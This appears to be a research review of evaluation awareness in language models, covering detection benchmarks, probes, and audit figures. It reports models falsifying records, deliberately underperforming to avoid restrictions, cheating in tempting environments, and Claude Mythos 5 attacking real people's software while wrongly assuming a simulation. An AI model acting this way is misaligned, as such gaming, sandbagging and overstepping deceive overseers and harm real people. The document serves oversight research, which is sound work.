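Current models can tell tests from real use fairly well when someone asks them to. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five closed questions about every transcript, choosing the questions that worked best for that model. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing. Among the closed models, the newest version from each company did best.

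Their measure also had a proxy problem, because all the models doing the rating tended to rate transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use. The identity of the model that wrote a transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the ratings of real conversations, and it could change the ranking of the models under study. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models (2026)* used probes instead and found that, in all six models it studied, probes on the activations separated test prompts from real ones with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. Like the probes for harmful requests, these may have detected only a difference in style between the two collections.

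An overall score also can't show how safe a test is. A model could limit its misbehavior to cases where it was nearly certain it was in real use, and an AUC of 0.89 doesn't measure how often it could be that certain.

Some models consider whether they are being tested in almost every run, without being asked. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs in one pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The model may have considered the possibility without concluding that it was true. Judging whether it can tell tests from real work would also require the rate in comparable real tasks. If that rate were also 96%, the test result would not be evidence that the model distinguishes the two.

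OpenAI has measured very low rates in real use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, looked for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario given to the model. They confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal coding conversations at OpenAI and about 0.03% of model turns in sampled ChatGPT traffic. These figures come from other models and count only reasoning that the models wrote down, so one can't subtract them from AISI's 96%.

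### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would have otherwise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one finding that reasoning models' remarks about being in a test have little effect on their behaviour, and another that whether a model recognises a test varies independently of whether it acts on that recognition. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses the term *evaluation invariance* for behaviour that stays the same whether or not the model believes it is in a test.

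Schoen and Nitishinskaya's figures for OpenAI's o3 show why a high rate of recognition is no substitute for measuring behaviour. They compared a late checkpoint from before safety training with the released model on two evaluations. The model could falsify records to avoid a penalty in one and deliberately answer badly to avoid restrictions in the other.

| Evaluation and model | Reasoned about oversight or grading | Misbehaved |
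|---|---|---|
| False records, late checkpoint | 54.9% | 95.2% |
| False records, released model | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Deliberate bad answers, late checkpoint | 23.5% | 1.7% |
| Deliberate bad answers, released model | 54.5% | 10.8% |

If such reasoning mainly led the model to behave well, the two columns should move in opposite directions, but they rose and fell together. The comparison can't isolate the effect of this reasoning, because the training between the two versions changed much else. The drop to 2.7% could also mean that the model still had such thoughts but had stopped writing them down, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet rule out.

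Matched pairs of test and real-use cases give better evidence. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, the opposite of what one would expect if they behaved well only when tested. Telling a model that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its performance. Telling it what the evaluation measured changed performance substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct. The useful proxy seems to be the model's guess about what the examiner wants, not the examiner's presence.

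One newer model did react to a single added line. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took an environment that tempts a model to cheat and added a sentence at the start of the prompt saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only went from 57% to 53%. The sentence also hints at what the benchmark measures, so it may have worked in the way Hsu and Arnesen describe. The experiment covers one environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. But Fable 5.2 cheated in almost none of the other environments built to tempt it, and it still cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws.

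Anthropic's figure for Claude Mythos 5.2 counts audit transcripts in which the model both treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. According to cheema, a reviewer with access to the model's internal activations examined each transcript, and an AI judge scored it on this combined criterion. The score reached the threshold in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Running the same audits with the relevant features suppressed, or with the signs of testing removed, would provide an estimate of that effect.

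A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into the software of real people unconnected to the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The investigators therefore recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated. Newer models attacked less, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains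 the improvement.

Making tests more realistic weakens the signs that they are tests, but removing those signs completely is difficult. Li and colleagues had models rewrite as many as nine of the final messages in real conversations, and the identity of the original model still influenced the ratings. Continuing real conversations with a new model could leave similar traces. Santos-Grueiro recommends adding evidence from a model's internal activations, since two models that act alike in a test may compute their answers differently. However, *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* points out that developers need data from real use to check whether a probe, or a model's written reasoning, reliably reveals awareness of tests.
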